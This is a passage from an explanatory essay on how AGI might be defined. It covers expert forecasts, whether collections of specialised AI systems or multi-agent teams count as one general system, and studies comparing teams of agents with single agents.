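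Both questions exclude work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Both are about when automation will be feasible, regardless of whether anyone adopts it.

In the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 participants, the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2047 and of every occupation being automated by 2116, 69 years later. A year earlier, the dates had been 2060 and 2164, a gap of 104 years. Researchers made these forecasts before any of the models discussed above existed. AI Impacts published a newer edition of the survey in September 2026.

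The gap is hard to justify logically. An occupation consists of tasks, including the task of coordinating the others. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation too, so the second date should be no later than the first.

The order of the questions may explain part of the difference. Before giving a date for all occupations, researchers considered particular ones, including one they expected to be among the last to become automatable. Thinking about that occupation first may have led them to give a later date. Alternatively, the phrase "every task" might bring to mind short, well-defined problems like those in benchmarks. This explanation is speculative, but it matches the results on real work, where models do much better on separate tasks than on whole projects.

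The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires AGI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. This is much harder than matching the median worker at most tasks, but easier in one respect than AI Impacts' standard, because it excludes plumbing and other mainly physical work.

The institute surveyed its experts in April and May 2026. Their median estimate was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The superforecasters' date matches AI Impacts' 2047 for every task, but the two are not equivalent, because the institute's dates apply only if AGI arrives this century. Without that condition, the date by which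 experts give AGI an even chance would be later than 2050.

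## How specialised systems are combined, and what counts as one system

AI Impacts' question about "every task" refers to "machines", and OpenAI's charter refers to "systems". Because both terms are plural, a large enough collection of narrow systems could meet either standard if people counted its results together.

### Scoring the best of many

The parity share P adds up the value of the tasks on which a system reaches the human baseline. The simplest way to score a collection is to credit it with every task that at least one of its members can do:

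P = Σ wᵢ · 1[max(sᵢ₁, sᵢ₂, …, sᵢₙ) ≥ hᵢ]

The weights wᵢ and baselines hᵢ are the same as for a single system. The n members' scores on task i are sᵢ₁ to sᵢₙ, and max selects the highest. If ten tasks have equal value and each of ten systems passes a different task and fails the other nine, each system has a parity share of 10%, but the collection has 100%, the same as one system that passes all ten.

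The separate systems that Marcus imagined taking over every job, one at a time, would be a collection of this kind. He grants that they would be impressive but objects that they would not be general. If the definition required most jobs, AGI would arrive when a system took over the job that pushed the total past the threshold, even though that system might only be able to grade timber.

This would be harder than it sounds, because many real jobs are not narrow. A system that fully replaced a project manager would have to read documents, talk to people, notice problems and change plans, so it would be far broader than Deep Blue. Marcus's objection is stronger against lists of separate tasks, which most benchmarks contain.

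The formula also assumes that every task reaches the system that can do it. In the example with ten systems, assigning tasks at random would get one task in ten done. A dispatcher, the component that splits up work and assigns it, would get nine in ten done if it chose correctly 90% of the time. Nearly all of the collection's usefulness therefore depends on a component that the formula leaves out. If a person assigns the tasks, the collection relies on that person's ability to choose the right system.

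Picking the highest score afterwards can also reward luck. If twenty systems each have an independent 10% chance of passing a task, at least one will pass 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). An employer who had to choose one in advance would succeed only 10% of the time. Running all twenty makes sense when the answers are easy to check, as with a computer program that either works or crashes. For a legal opinion, finding the good answer among twenty could take as much skill as writing it.

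### Proposals for building general ability from parts

Researchers hoped to build general ability out of separate programs long before anyone defined AGI by paid work. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that the bottom-up approach to AI, which started with machines that sense and move, would meet the traditional top-down approach, which started with programs that reason. He expected fully intelligent machines to result when the two were joined, which he compared to driving the "golden spike" that completed the first railway across the United States.

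A reasoning program can manipulate the word "cup" according to rules, but the word means something only to the people who read the output. Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist at Princeton, named this the symbol grounding problem. In a 1990 paper, he rejected as "hopelessly modular" the expectation that attaching a separate vision program would give the word a meaning for the machine. He held that the only viable approach was to build up from the senses to symbols.

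Harnad's objection is about meaning, so it does not affect a task-parity definition directly. A machine assembled from parts might sort cups faultlessly without understanding what a cup is. If Harnad was right, this lack of understanding would be a reason to deny that the machine was intelligent, but it would not change how well the machine performed the task.

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, made a much more detailed proposal, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). Sotala (2020), an online glossary entry, describes a service as an AI system that does a particular task and produces a limited result using limited time and resources. Superhuman translation would count as a service, even though it requires detailed knowledge of many subjects, including history and engineering.

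Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, pictures all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers part of the space, like a tile on a floor. A broad service is a large tile, and a gap between tiles is a task that no service can do yet. A dispatcher has to find the right tile for each request. Drexler suggests describing every task and every service by a long list of numbers, a vector, and comparing them with a standard measure of similarity:

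similarity(t, s) = (t · s) / (‖t‖ ‖s‖)

The result is close to 1 when the task vector t and the service vector s point in nearly the same direction, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. In 2019, one search method could already find 100 close matches among more than ten million vectors within milliseconds on a single processor, and the Chinese retailer Alibaba used it to recommend products. A service whose vector is close to a task's may still do the task badly, so Drexler wanted developers to train the vectors until closeness predicted performance.

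If no existing service can do a task, Drexler's collection can use other services to develop one, and it can fall back on slower and more expensive services that carry out AI research. In his slides for a 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler writes that the "C" in CAIS does the work of the "G" in AGI. In his view, services that can keep extending themselves in this way already constitute general artificial intelligence, even without a single agent in charge, which he considers unnecessary.

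Drexler and Marcus therefore disagree less than they appear to. Marcus's collection is a fixed set of systems, one for each existing job, whereas Drexler's CAIS can develop new services, and much of its generality comes from that ability. Drexler would divide the work of developing services among specialists too, with one service recommending a design and another choosing a training method. But together these specialists have to handle almost any new request, and a collection that could do so would no longer be narrow in the sense that worried Marcus.

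Part of Drexler's case has held up poorly. He found it difficult to imagine what "single-system generalization" could mean across the full range of human knowledge. OpenAI published its paper on the language model GPT-2 a month later, and one of that model's successors, GPT-6 Astra, now does mathematics, programming and office work. His expectation that broad systems would coordinate narrower ones has held up better, since developers routinely connect language models to search engines, calculators and other programs.

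Developers combine specialised systems partly to save computing power. Early versions of ChatGPT often made illegal chess moves, while Stockfish, a free chess program, could beat every human player. A developer could give ChatGPT superhuman chess ability by passing moves between the two programs. A language model might eventually learn to play as well as Stockfish, but it would probably need far more computing power per move. The case for combining specialised systems is weaker where skill in one field improves performance in another, because separate systems would miss that benefit.

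In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) extend the cost argument to a whole economy. They consider it plausible that AGI will first appear as a "patchwork" of AI agents, none of them AGI by itself, that pass tasks to whichever agent has the most skill or the best tools. AGI would then be a "state of affairs" rather than an entity. The most capable models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough, which creates demand for many specialised agents. Shared technical standards, such as the Model Context Protocol, help these agents find and use one another's abilities.

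A patchwork AGI might not arrive on a clear date. Tomašev and colleagues think it could form gradually, or suddenly if someone adds a better dispatcher to a network whose agents already have the necessary skills. They suggest looking for networks that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general.

This standard is stricter than best-of-many scoring because a patchwork AGI requires cooperation that produces abilities the individual members lack. The ten systems that each pass one task have a combined parity share of 100%, but they would not meet the standard, because each system can do its task without the others. Marcus's collection would fail for the same reason.

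The role of people in the patchwork is less clear. Tomašev and colleagues write that the main human role would be orchestration and verification. Later they say that a network that hires people would qualify in a weaker sense if it set the objectives and coordinated the work itself, and gave people only narrow or physical tasks. A network that people orchestrate would not meet that condition, and it would hardly be "highly autonomous" in the charter's sense.

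A different argument for collections is that they would think better than a single system. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) draw on research about human groups, including a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page on when diverse problem solvers can outperform experts. Members who think differently explore more solutions, and some keep pursuing an idea after others have given up on it. For decades, most doctors blamed stomach acid for peptic ulcers, while a few dissenters kept pursuing the correct hypothesis that bacteria caused them. A group can also include both cautious and speculative members, while one researcher would struggle to be both.

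Singer and Garzino Demo expect AI teams to gain these benefits without the personal friction of human teams, often with negligible computation. Their evidence comes mainly from mathematical models and the history of science, so it does not show how well AI agents cooperate. It also concerns discovery more than ordinary paid work such as payroll, which rarely needs a dissenting minority.

### One job, several specialists

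Tomašev and colleagues illustrate cooperation with a financial report that a team of four agents produces. To make the job more specific, suppose that a pension fund asks whether a manufacturer's profits are growing, leaving out a division that the manufacturer sold in March. The work might go like this:

1. A dispatcher divides the request into finding documents, extracting figures, analysing trends and writing the report.
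2. It assigns the search to an agent that can use the internet, which collects market news and the company's filings.
3. An agent that specialises in reading documents takes revenue and net income from the filings.
4. An agent that can write and run code uses the figures and the news to calculate trends.
5. The dispatcher merges the results into a report, and a separate agent checks it before the pension fund sees it.

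The checking agent and the sold division are additions to the original example. Each step is within some agent's ability, and the team produces a report that, by stipulation, no agent could have produced alone.

The dispatcher might assign a job to the wrong specialist. If the filings are scanned images and it sends them to an agent that reads only text, the agent may return nothing or, worse, a guess. To avoid this, the dispatcher needs information about what each specialist can do and must be able to identify what the job requires. That takes some knowledge of every field involved, though less than the specialists have.

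The team can also lose context. If the dispatcher asks the document agent for "revenue and net income" without mentioning the sold division, the agent will correctly copy the company's totals. The coding agent will then find a sharp fall in profits after March and may search the news for an explanation. Each agent has followed its instructions, but the report does not answer the pension fund's question.

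In that case it is hard to say who made the mistake. Tomašev and colleagues mention the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many agents contribute to a result. If the checking agent receives only the figures and the draft, it can confirm that they agree, but it needs the original request to notice that the sold division should not be there.

Small error rates also compound from one handoff to the next. If each handoff succeeds 98% of the time, errors are independent, and any error makes the whole chain fail, a chain of twenty handoffs succeeds about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). If checking caught and repaired half of the errors, each handoff would succeed 99% of the time and the chain about 82% of the time. For the chain to succeed 95% of the time, each handoff would have to succeed about 99.75% of the time.

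In some ways, mistakes matter less in real projects, because later steps can reveal earlier ones and some do no harm. One agent working alone would also make errors, but it would not have to hand the job over and explain it twenty times. A team therefore does better only if its extra skill makes up for what it loses in the handoffs.

### Does a team do better than one agent?

A team of agents that makes ten calls to a language model uses much more computation than an agent that makes one. If the team does better, the reason may be teamwork or the extra computation. Several studies in 2025 and 2026 tried to separate the two effects.

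Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested one agent and five kinds of team on questions that required linking several facts, such as finding a person's employer and then the city where that employer started. The single agent and each team had the same total limit on "thinking tokens", the word fragments a model produces while working out an answer. The sequential team split a question into ordered steps, and the parallel team worked on separate parts at once. A third team gave its members roles such as solver and sceptic. Members of the debate team criticised each other's answers, and in the "best answer" team a judge chose among independent attempts.

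These are the average shares of correct answers over four models and two sets of questions:

| Design | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 29.0% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Sequential team | 36.4% | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Parallel team | 32.2% | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Team with roles | 36.3% | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Debate | 37.0% | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Best answer | 28.0% | 33.3% | 42.0% |

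A single agent did best on average at 1,000 tokens, and several other designs almost matched it at 10,000. Most teams beat it at 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela discount that result because 100 tokens were too few for useful reasoning. Some models were also exceptions to the pattern, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, with which debate beat the plain single agent on the harder set of questions.

Tran and Kiela explain the general pattern with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that a team passes on. If the messages derive only from C, then

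I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary cannot contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises. In the pension fund's report, the instruction about the sold division was in C but missing from M.

The theorem guarantees an advantage only to a single agent that makes perfect use of its input, which real models don't do. Tran and Kiela tested this by corrupting the input. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent stayed ahead of the sequential team. At 70% the team was clearly better, apparently because splitting the work into steps helped it filter out nonsense. Adding irrelevant sentences did not put the team ahead, so its advantage depended on the kind of corruption.

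Their error analysis also gives a real example of best-of-many scoring. With the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 1,175 hard questions, the single agent and the sequential team were both right on 265. Only the single agent was right on another 124, and only the team on another 72. The single agent therefore scored 33% and the team 29%, but counting a question as correct when either was right would give 39%. No system in the experiment achieved 39%. To do so, a dispatcher would have had to pick the right answer every time only one of the two was right.

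*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) optimised a single agent and a team that included a planner and an executor, then compared them with the same number of model calls. The team's success rate was 1.5 percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.80). When the team could use two to three times as much computing, both had a success rate of 73.9%.

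Teams of agents do much better than a single agent on some tasks. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared one agent with several team designs on tasks that involve using tools. On a set of financial research tasks, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than the single agent, because its members could gather different information at the same time for the coordinator to combine.

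On PlanCraft, which tests planning in the game Minecraft, every team scored between 39% and 70% lower than the single agent, which scored 0.568. Each move depended on the one before, so dividing the plan only created extra work. Teams gained little on Workbench, a set of office tasks, where a team without a central coordinator scored 5.6% higher than one agent. On a test of software repairs, the best team scored 2.1% lower than one agent.

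Whether work can be split into parallel parts therefore seems to matter more than how many agents do it. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), a summary of the research, reports 180 configurations and a model that correctly predicted the best design for 87% of new tasks. An ensemble could use such a model to decide whether to give a task to a team or to one agent.

Anthropic found a similar advantage for parallel work in building a research tool. A team of agents, with Claude Opus 4 leading and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 searching, outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on the company's internal test. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. The team divided up the companies, while the single agent searched one after another and failed to find the answer. But Anthropic attributes the gains mainly to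 the team using enough tokens, and the comparison did not hold token use equal.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies, including those by Tran and Kiela and by Kim and colleagues, to see how much a team's advantage depends on the baseline. Teams beat a single answer from one agent in 123 comparisons, but 53 of those teams lost their advantage when the agent could answer several times and take a vote. On average, teams scored 4.2 percentage points below baselines that used repeated answers or a matched budget.

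In one study in the audit, by Choi and colleagues, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average. A vote among five agents before any debate was right 74.7% of the time, but after the agents debated, this fell to 71.5%. The improvement over a single answer therefore came from having five attempts, and debate reduced it.

Discussion can lower accuracy because agents persuade each other of wrong answers as well as right ones. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's simple model of this, each round turns a wrong answer right with probability a, and a right answer wrong with probability b. Discussion lowers average accuracy whenever it starts above

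p* = a / (a + b)

If a is 30% and b is 10%, the threshold is 75%. Agents that are right 60% of the time would improve to 66% after one round, while agents that are right 80% of the time would fall to 78%. This would help explain why teams of weaker models often gain more from discussion. The model assumes that an agent is equally easy to persuade no matter how many others disagree with it, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

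Discussion can add information only if agents know different things. In the clearest case, three agents each hold one random digit, 0 or 1, and have to say whether the total is odd or even. One or two agents can do no better than guessing, but all three together can always answer. Even then, the agents have to share what they know and use it correctly. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the evidence for four-option multiple-choice questions among agents running on a freely available model, the agents debated and still did worse than random guessing.

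These experiments are only partial evidence about ensembles of specialists, because most of the teams consist of copies of one general model in different roles, with the same training and blind spots. Singer and Garzino Demo think that giving one model different roles can bring some of the benefits of diversity, but that models with different designs and training data are far less likely to make the same mistakes. The experiments do count against the broader claim that dividing work among agents makes a system more capable regardless of what the agents are.

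*Controlling Performance and Budget of a Centralized Multi-agent LLM System* (2025) found a limited benefit from combining two different models. A small model learned when to consult OpenAI's much stronger o3 and how to phrase its questions so that o3 gave better answers. When it could consult o3 freely, the pair did better than o3 alone on three of four sets of problems and matched it on the fourth.

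Most definitions of AGI also do not require an equal budget. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by whether systems outperform people, so a team of systems that uses ten times as much computing to do so still qualifies. The budget matters if the definition requires AI to cost no more than a worker, or if someone claims that cooperation itself has produced a new ability.

### Where one system ends

Marcus's objection requires a way to count systems, which is difficult for modern AI products. A language model that uses a calculator seems to be one system with a tool, much as an accountant with a calculator is one person. The model has to identify when a calculation is needed, enter the right numbers and interpret the result. If the same model only passes moves to and from the chess engine Stockfish, it contributes almost nothing to the play, and it would be odd to call the model good at chess, even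 though the two together play very well.

A test score measures a model and its harness software together. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles with one harness and 99.9% with another.

Some products switch between models automatically. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT sent easier questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower model that reasoned at length. To users this was one system with one name, though it was built from at least two models and a router that chose between them.

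A mixture-of-experts network divides work inside a single model among many small networks, called experts. Another component activates a few of them for each piece of text. Drexler cites a translation system from 2017 that selected from thousands of experts. During training, the experts came to specialise in particular features of grammar and meaning, although the developers had not assigned them any specialities. Drexler takes this as evidence that even tasks that seem indivisible lead to a division of labour.

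Singer and Garzino Demo nevertheless count such a network as one system. Its experts train together to reduce the same overall error and share much of their structure, so they tend to share weaknesses too. They also say that a model criticising its own work is not a team, because the critic has the same gaps in its knowledge as the writer. Their view is compatible with Drexler's. A brain has specialised parts and is still one system, so having parts cannot be what stops an ensemble from counting as one.

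Metaculus, a forecasting website, asks people to predict when the first general AI system will appear, so it needed a rule for what counts as one system. Its question on "weakly general" AI requires one unified system to pass several different tests. This excludes a set of sub-systems that are each specialised for one test and merely cobbled together. A unified system should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report on its progress while it plays a video game.

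The rule would exclude a package of two unconnected programs, one that takes exams and one that plays a game. It is less clear whether it would exclude a language model that hands the game to a specialised program, reads that program's records and describes what happened. The description could be accurate even though the language model had no part in choosing the moves. Forecasters would have to judge how much integration is enough.

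The same issue arose over OpenAI's claims in September 2026. Within days of declaring the "AGI era", the company announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations that describe how fluids move. According to the AGI Society, an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra produced the proposed proof, and Astra then helped put it into a form a computer could verify. The AGI Society pointed out that abilities shown across several AI systems are not necessarily abilities of Astra.

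People can easily make this mistake when a company releases several impressive results at once. The mistake would also undermine the test that Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, proposed, which the AGI Society includes in its comparison. They listed ten very different tasks and said that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. If a company built eight systems that completed one task each, it would have an impressive record but no evidence that any of the systems was general.

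### Tests of unity

One could ask how closely the parts of a system work together, rather than how many models it contains. One test is whether the parts share a memory, meaning that relevant information reaches whichever part needs it, even if the agents do not all have access to the same file. For example, a tester could mention the sold division at the start of the pension fund's job and see whether the agent that extracts the figures takes it into account.

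A second test is whether the agents share what they learn. If a client corrects how one agent reads a company's accounts, another agent in a unified system should not repeat the mistake with a different company's accounts. Copies of the same model start with the same training, but what one copy learns during a job stays with that copy unless software passes it on.

Whether one agent is responsible for the whole task also matters. That agent would keep the original request, check the finished work against it and send back anything wrong, which a dispatcher that only forwards messages does not do. The agent need not be able to do every part itself, just as an architect can be responsible for a building without knowing how to weld.

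Applied to the arrangements above, the tests give roughly these results:

| Arrangement | Shared memory | Shared learning | One agent answerable for the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts network | Yes | Yes, during training | Yes, the model as a whole |
| Language model that calls a chess program | Partly, since the chess program sees only the board | No | Yes, the language model |
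| Product that switches between models | Yes, if each model receives the whole conversation | Not necessarily | Only if some part checks the answer |
| Team with a dispatcher | Only what the messages contain | Only if software passes it on | Yes, if the dispatcher keeps the request and checks the work |
| Market of independent agents | Limited to what agents trade or publish | Limited in the same way | Often no |
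| Marcus's separate system for every job | No | No | Only within each job |

The results are matters of degree, and reasonable people could fill in some cells differently. A human company would also get mixed marks. Its employees share some records, forget to pass on much of what they learn, and usually have a manager who is responsible for the result. Nobody would call the company one person, although it can do things no employee could do alone.

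Whether a definition of AGI should require a single system depends on the definition's purpose. An employer who wants finished reports has little reason to care how many models wrote them. But the distinction matters to someone who wants to know whether engineers have built a general system, because Marcus's collection could do every existing job without containing one. A patchwork falls between such a collection and a single general system, because its members might become closely integrated without any one of them becoming general.

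A tester can make the comparison fairer without settling the philosophical question. The developers would fix the whole system in advance, including its dispatcher, and every task would enter through the same point, with no person choosing the specialist. The tester would then report both the collection's result and that of its best single member. If the dispatcher is right nine times in ten, the collection of ten systems that each pass one task would complete 90% of the tasks on average, while its best member would complete 10%.

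## Unfamiliar tasks, transfer and the limits of a collection

The collection's score of 90% applies only to the ten tasks on the tester's list. If none of the ten systems can do an eleventh task, the collection fails at it even with a perfect dispatcher. The strongest argument against calling such a collection a general system is that it covers only the tasks its builders foresaw.

Suppose a new law requires shops to report the carbon emissions of their deliveries. A collection built before the law might have one system that reads statutes, one that plans lorry routes and one that keeps accounts, but none that writes emissions reports. If the collection can combine those three skills, it may manage the report. Otherwise the shop has to wait for a developer to build another specialist system. A collection that can combine its skills and one that can't would get the same score on a test written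 before the law.

### Why builders cannot prepare for everything

Even without new skills, familiar ones combine in far too many ways for builders to prepare a specialist for each. The number of ways to choose k skills from n is

C(n, k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!)

where n! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n. For 50 skills, this gives:

| Skills combined | Combinations of 50 skills | Combinations that a 51st skill would add |
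|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 50 |
| 3 | 19,600 | 1,225 |
| 4 | 230,300 | 19,600 |

A developer who finished one specialist system a day would need more than 600 years to build one for every set of four skills drawn from 50. A 51st skill would add more than 50 years.

These numbers overstate the problem, because many combinations are useless. Few jobs require both tax law and pastry-making. Even a useful combination doesn't always need its own specialist. A translator and then a lawyer can deal with a foreign contract, as long as the translation preserves what the lawyer needs.

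Other combinations of tasks are harder to divide among narrow systems. O'Reilly's *Closer to AGI?*, a commentary on an early general-purpose AI system, gives the hypothetical example of asking a chess program why it rejected a move. A language model that receives only the chosen move can make up a plausible reason, but to give the true one it needs the chess program's comparison of the moves, which the program may not have stored in a form that other systems can read.

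The combinations argument therefore rules out a collection that needs a separate specialist for every combination, but not a collection of fifty specialists that another component can combine well.

### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine whose every reply is prepared in advance. Its programmers list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine searches the list for conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next sentence. After the person answers, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

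The machine could talk sensibly about anything for an hour, yet Block concluded that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other, so that his games look brilliant even though he contributes nothing to them.

Block's machine is an extreme case of an ensemble. Each entry handles exactly one situation, and the search acts as the dispatcher by choosing which entry to use. The machine's replies can depend on anything said earlier in the hour-long conversation, so it can seem to learn, but it carries nothing over to the next conversation.

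The obvious objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. Block considered a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. If an hour-long conversation contains 100 of these sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe.

Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, calculated how short a conversation could expose a machine that looks up memorised replies in a table. He took an estimate that the universe can hold at most about 10¹²⁰ bits of information and generously raised it to 10²⁰⁰. The table doubles in size with every additional bit of conversation, so it would exceed even that limit after about log₂(10²⁰⁰), or roughly 670 bits. English carries about five bits per word, so the machine would run out of room after about 140 words, which take less than a minute to say.

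Block was attacking the definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. One logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition, so his machine did not have to be buildable. Shieber accepts this but makes a point about evidence: in the actual universe, a system that can converse sensibly for a minute on any subject must be doing something other than looking up replies.

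*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes critics in a related debate who went further, arguing that a program compact enough to exist would need to represent abstract concepts and be able to learn and reason. They held that nothing else would explain how it fits so many good answers into so little space. The paper presents this argument as interesting but does not endorse it.

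This defence works for open-ended conversation but not for a fixed list of jobs. GDPval has 1,320 tasks and Nilsson's source listed about 1,500 jobs, few enough that a rich company could prepare for each one separately. Something like Block's machine could therefore meet a task-parity definition with a published list much more easily than it could pass the Turing test.

Shieber's argument also suggests that testers could address this problem by choosing tests at random from a very large set. Suppose a system can respond sensibly to fewer than half of all possible conversations. He calculates that its chance of succeeding in at least three-quarters of 1,000 random ones is about 1 in 10²⁷. Similarly, if builders had prepared a collection for 5,000 of the 230,300 sets of four skills, only about 22 of 1,000 random draws would be among those 5,000. To pass most of the draws, the collection would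 have to combine skills in ways its builders had not arranged. The test would still miss any skill the testers had not thought of.

McDermott (2013) rejects Block's verdict on the machine itself. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, he argues that software could generate the table automatically from a working model of a human mind, through a series of steps that replace calculation with stored answers. If the original program were intelligent, he sees no reason to deny that the "optimized" version is too. *Behaviorism and psychologism* also objects to Block's argument, but on the grounds that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes.

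McDermott's reply weakens the claim that lookup can never be intelligent, but it does little to support the case for a collection of narrow systems. His lookup table gets its range from a program that already models a whole mind. A collection of specialists has no such source unless its developers or one of its components provides one.

### Where the generality goes

A defender of ensembles can answer the problem of the eleventh task by improving the dispatcher. To produce the emissions report, the dispatcher would have to interpret the new law, work out that emissions depend on distances and vehicles, and notice that the accounts record the cost of fuel but not the quantity. If the dispatcher could do this for almost any new request, it would itself be a general system, and the ensemble would be general because it contained that dispatcher.

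Many current products resemble this, with a language model that calls other programs for tasks it does badly. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that this makes language a gateway to ever-broader abilities. The narrow programs add skill at particular tasks, while the model supplies most of the breadth.

A collection of specialist systems might still outperform most professionals even if its dispatcher has only modest skill. But the dispatcher must be able to recognise bad work, or the specialists' skill will be wasted whenever one of them misinterprets a request.

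A different defence is that an ensemble can build the specialists it lacks, as Drexler's services would. A reader of *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, an online essay, distinguishes three possible designs:

- a system that applies one process to every task;
- a system that needs special-purpose processes but can create them when a new kind of task arrives;
- a system with a fixed set of special-purpose processes and little ability to go beyond them.

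The reader argued that the important boundary lies between the fixed set and the other two. The essay's author largely agreed and replied that a fixed set had never seemed a plausible model of general intelligence, because the world contains too many kinds of problem.

A collection that creates its own specialists learns as a whole, even if no member changes. But if engineers have to notice the gap, gather the data and train the new specialist, the company and its staff are doing the learning. Adams and colleagues' rule against reprogramming separates the two cases.

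The cost of each new specialist is also informative. If the hundredth takes as much data and computing as the first, the collection has grown without getting better at learning. If later specialists become cheaper because they reuse what earlier ones learned, the collection has transfer. (Some definitions of intelligence use a related quantity, skill-acquisition efficiency, which measures how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of experience and built-in knowledge.)

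Defenders of ensembles can also point out that brains have specialised parts. The essay's example is prosopagnosia, a condition in which people cannot tell faces apart but can usually still distinguish other objects. In adults, damage to one region of the visual cortex can cause it. A very rare condition impairs the recognition of objects but leaves face recognition intact.

Experience narrows these abilities further. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. People have general intelligence despite these specialised parts, so having specialised parts does not rule it out.

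But brains can also change what their parts do. In people born blind, regions that normally handle vision take over other work, such as reading braille. Companies adapt similarly by retraining staff or hiring new people. Marcus's collection, with one system for each existing job, cannot retrain its systems or add new ones.

The argument from unforeseen tasks therefore still holds, but it depends on how the whole system handles those tasks and whether learning in one area helps it in others, rather than on how many parts it has. A collection with a capable dispatcher and shared learning could do better on both than a single network. Testers can check the first without looking inside the system by withholding some tasks until it is finished, and the second by training it in one area and measuring the change in another.

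### One compact method or many narrow ones

Researchers also disagree about what general ability consists of. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* contrasts two hypotheses. Under the compact hypothesis, a general intelligence uses a single efficient method that works on most real-world problems. Under the ensemble hypothesis, no single method works on most of these problems, or any that does is hopelessly inefficient, so a general intelligence has to select, create and combine many narrow methods.

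The hypotheses predict different amounts of transfer. If general ability is compact, a system that gets better at predicting the weather should also get somewhat better at predicting sales, because both tasks use the same method. If general ability is an ensemble, the system would mostly have to learn to predict sales separately. According to the essay, AI would also improve more slowly in that case, since each advance would help with fewer tasks.

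The author leans towards the ensemble hypothesis, mostly because people seem to become good at chess or the piano by developing specialised brain circuits for it. Another reader adds that practice at one skill rarely makes people better at unrelated ones.

The essay also cites the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. A method that does better on some problems must do worse on others. The usual reply is that real problems have structure, while most possible problems are random noise that nobody will ever need to solve. The theorems therefore rule out a method that works for every possible problem, but a method that works for most problems on Earth remains possible. How much structure real problems have, and whether one method can exploit it, are empirical questions.

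The author acknowledges that the evidence from brains is not decisive either. Evolution modifies what already exists, so it might have produced an ensemble early on and then been unable to reach a more compact design.

Poor transfer between skills is also limited evidence that a system lacks a general way of learning, because a system can have a compact way of learning and still end up with mostly separate skills. The reader who distinguished the three designs points out that much of what a chess player learns concerns particular arrangements of pieces. That knowledge would be useless in the board game Go even if the player had learned it through one universal method.

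This reader's alternative seems to fit the evidence best. The world follows simple principles, but historical accident has made its parts very different, so the best strategy may be a general way of learning specialised methods. Under this view, the compact hypothesis is roughly right about learning and the ensemble hypothesis about the resulting skills. A better learning process would let a system master a new field faster, but would not immediately improve everything the system already does.

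Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent machine would be much more compact than a person yet learn and reason better. No existing system fits that description.

*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an essay written for a prize competition, predicts by contrast that 1,000 separate narrow networks would outperform a single AGI, given equal data, computing power and memory, and a real business or military objective. It argues that a general system would take longer to train and check, and would have to run an enormous network to answer even the simplest question.

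Training 1,000 separate networks is a reasonable bet when the objective is known in advance, because the builders can then choose which networks to train. It is less attractive if the networks need much of the same knowledge. If 600 of them have to read English, the builders must either teach English to each one separately or train one shared language model and then adapt it, and the result of that is no longer a set of separate narrow networks.

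The essay also claims that nature produced general intelligence only once, when repeated ice ages favoured whatever could adapt fastest. Even if that history is right, it supports a narrower conclusion than the bet, namely that specialists do well while conditions stay the same, and the benefits of general ability outweigh its drawbacks when conditions change.

### Language as a single task

Learning to predict the next word is one candidate for the compact method. Agüera y Arcas argues that it gives a system much broader abilities, and he calls language "AGI-complete" for this reason. In their 2023 essay, he and Norvig based their claim that AGI had arrived on language models' ability to do things that nobody had directly trained them to do.

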